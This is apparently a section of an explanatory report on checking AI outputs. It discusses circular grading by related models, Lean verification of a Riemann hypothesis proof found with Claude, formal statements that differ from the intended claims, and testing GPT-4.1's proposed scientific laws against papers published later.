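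The Llama version of DoGMaTiQ gave these ten systems highly inflated scores. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.32 with a ranking based on lists written by people, compared with 0.73 for the Claude version. So taking the facts from documents was not enough to prevent circular scores when related models chose which facts mattered.

Li and colleagues did not test Claude without the documents, so they can't tell how much the documents, rather than other factors, contributed to its better lists. They also expect the Claude version to inflate the scores of reporting systems built on Claude.

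### Checking a formal proof

In mathematics, software can sometimes check a whole argument. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

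In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, describes running the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All 175,187 files compiled, and both Lean's kernel and a separately written one accepted the proof. The kernels did the checking, so this was not the self-check it would have been if Claude had merely read the proof and approved it. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

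Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's official kernel then checked that proof. So when con-leche accepts a proof by Claude, the reason to trust it is the kernel's check of the consistency proof, not Claude's approval of its own work.

Checkers are software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people use several because a bug in one will probably not be in the others. But de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes a false proof that passed two checkers through separate bugs, both since fixed. Many more checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and six kernels also accepted a much shorter version that a colleague of Alpöge's posted on 25 November.

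Mathematicians could know that the hypothesis was true before they could follow why, because a valid proof can be hard to understand. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages long two days after the release and still relied on the Lean version for some steps.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A checker can establish that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write it in Lean as:

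for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Suppose a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n > 2. That statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a to be both greater than 10 and less than 5, the statement would be true because no number meets that condition. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would not be evidence for Fermat's theorem.

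A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the claim people associate with it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one paper about a conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proved a corollary instead.

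The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. Because the statement existed before the proof, nobody could have weakened it to make this proof work.

Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

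Using the proof to check the definitions is reasonable, though it sounds circular. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist, so a proof is evidence against that kind of mistake. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a longer list could make the theorem easier to prove, so people still need to read the definitions.

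Mathematicians often have an AI model translate a written proof into Lean. The model may replace a faulty step in the written proof with a valid one, and Lean will then accept the result. This proves the theorem if the formal statement is right, but the written argument is still wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) discuss this problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and argue that there is a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A reader who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

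### Testing theories on later results

Few scientific theories can be proved in Lean, but researchers can test their predictions. When a language model proposes a theory, it is hard to show that the evidence for it is use-novel (not used to build the theory), because the model may have seen almost any published result in training. Results that appeared after the theory was finished avoid this problem.

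Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written theories this way in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed laws about AI and language processing, such as that one factor improves another under certain conditions. It sometimes relied on its memory alone and sometimes also received papers from June 2025 or earlier. A language model then derived about five predictions from each law, and the researchers compared these with papers from July to December 2025.

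GPT-4.1 was asked for some laws that were likely to be accurate and others that were new. It also estimated how likely its laws were to be true.

| Laws | GPT-4.1's own estimate | Laws with at least one relevant later paper | Average support among relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 79% | 45% | 88% |
| Accurate, with papers | 83% | 51% | 90% |
| New, from memory | 67% | 4% | 34% |
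| New, with papers | 76% | 16% | 61% |

GPT-4.1 was slightly underconfident about the laws it wrote for accuracy and very overconfident about those it wrote for novelty. For laws written from memory, its estimate fell by only 12 points when it aimed for novelty, while support in later papers fell by 54 points. A self-check would therefore have missed most of the drop. However, the 34% figure comes from only 34 laws, because hardly anyone had tested the others.

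Later results do not always test a law severely. Next year's papers will probably support a law that restates common knowledge, such as that larger models usually perform better. Researchers also tend to publish successes, as Jansen and colleagues point out, so evidence against a law may never appear. Researchers could measure how often false laws pass by reversing some of the laws and putting them through the same process.

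A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also decided whether each paper supported a prediction. It comes from a different company than GPT-4.1 and followed written criteria about what a paper had to compare, but its mistakes could still distort the results. If half of the relevant papers really supported a set of laws, and the judge misread one in five of the others as support, the reported support would be 60% instead of 50%. Experts could check a sample of these decisions, since the later papers are available to everyone.

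The table compares these checks.

| Check | What it adds | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Solving again with the answer hidden | Another attempt that the first answer can't influence | The same knowledge and perception, which often produce the same mistake |
| MirageCheck | An observation of the one feature that separates two answers | The model's ability to see that feature and use what it records |
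| Running a program | The program's actual output | Whoever chose the tests and expected results |
| Comparing with sources | Text that can contradict the answer | The accuracy of the sources, and the choice of which facts matter |
| Checking a formal proof | A test of every logical step | The formal statement and the checking software |
| Testing on later results | Findings that did not exist when the model wrote the theory | The choice of predictions, and the judge that matches them to findings |
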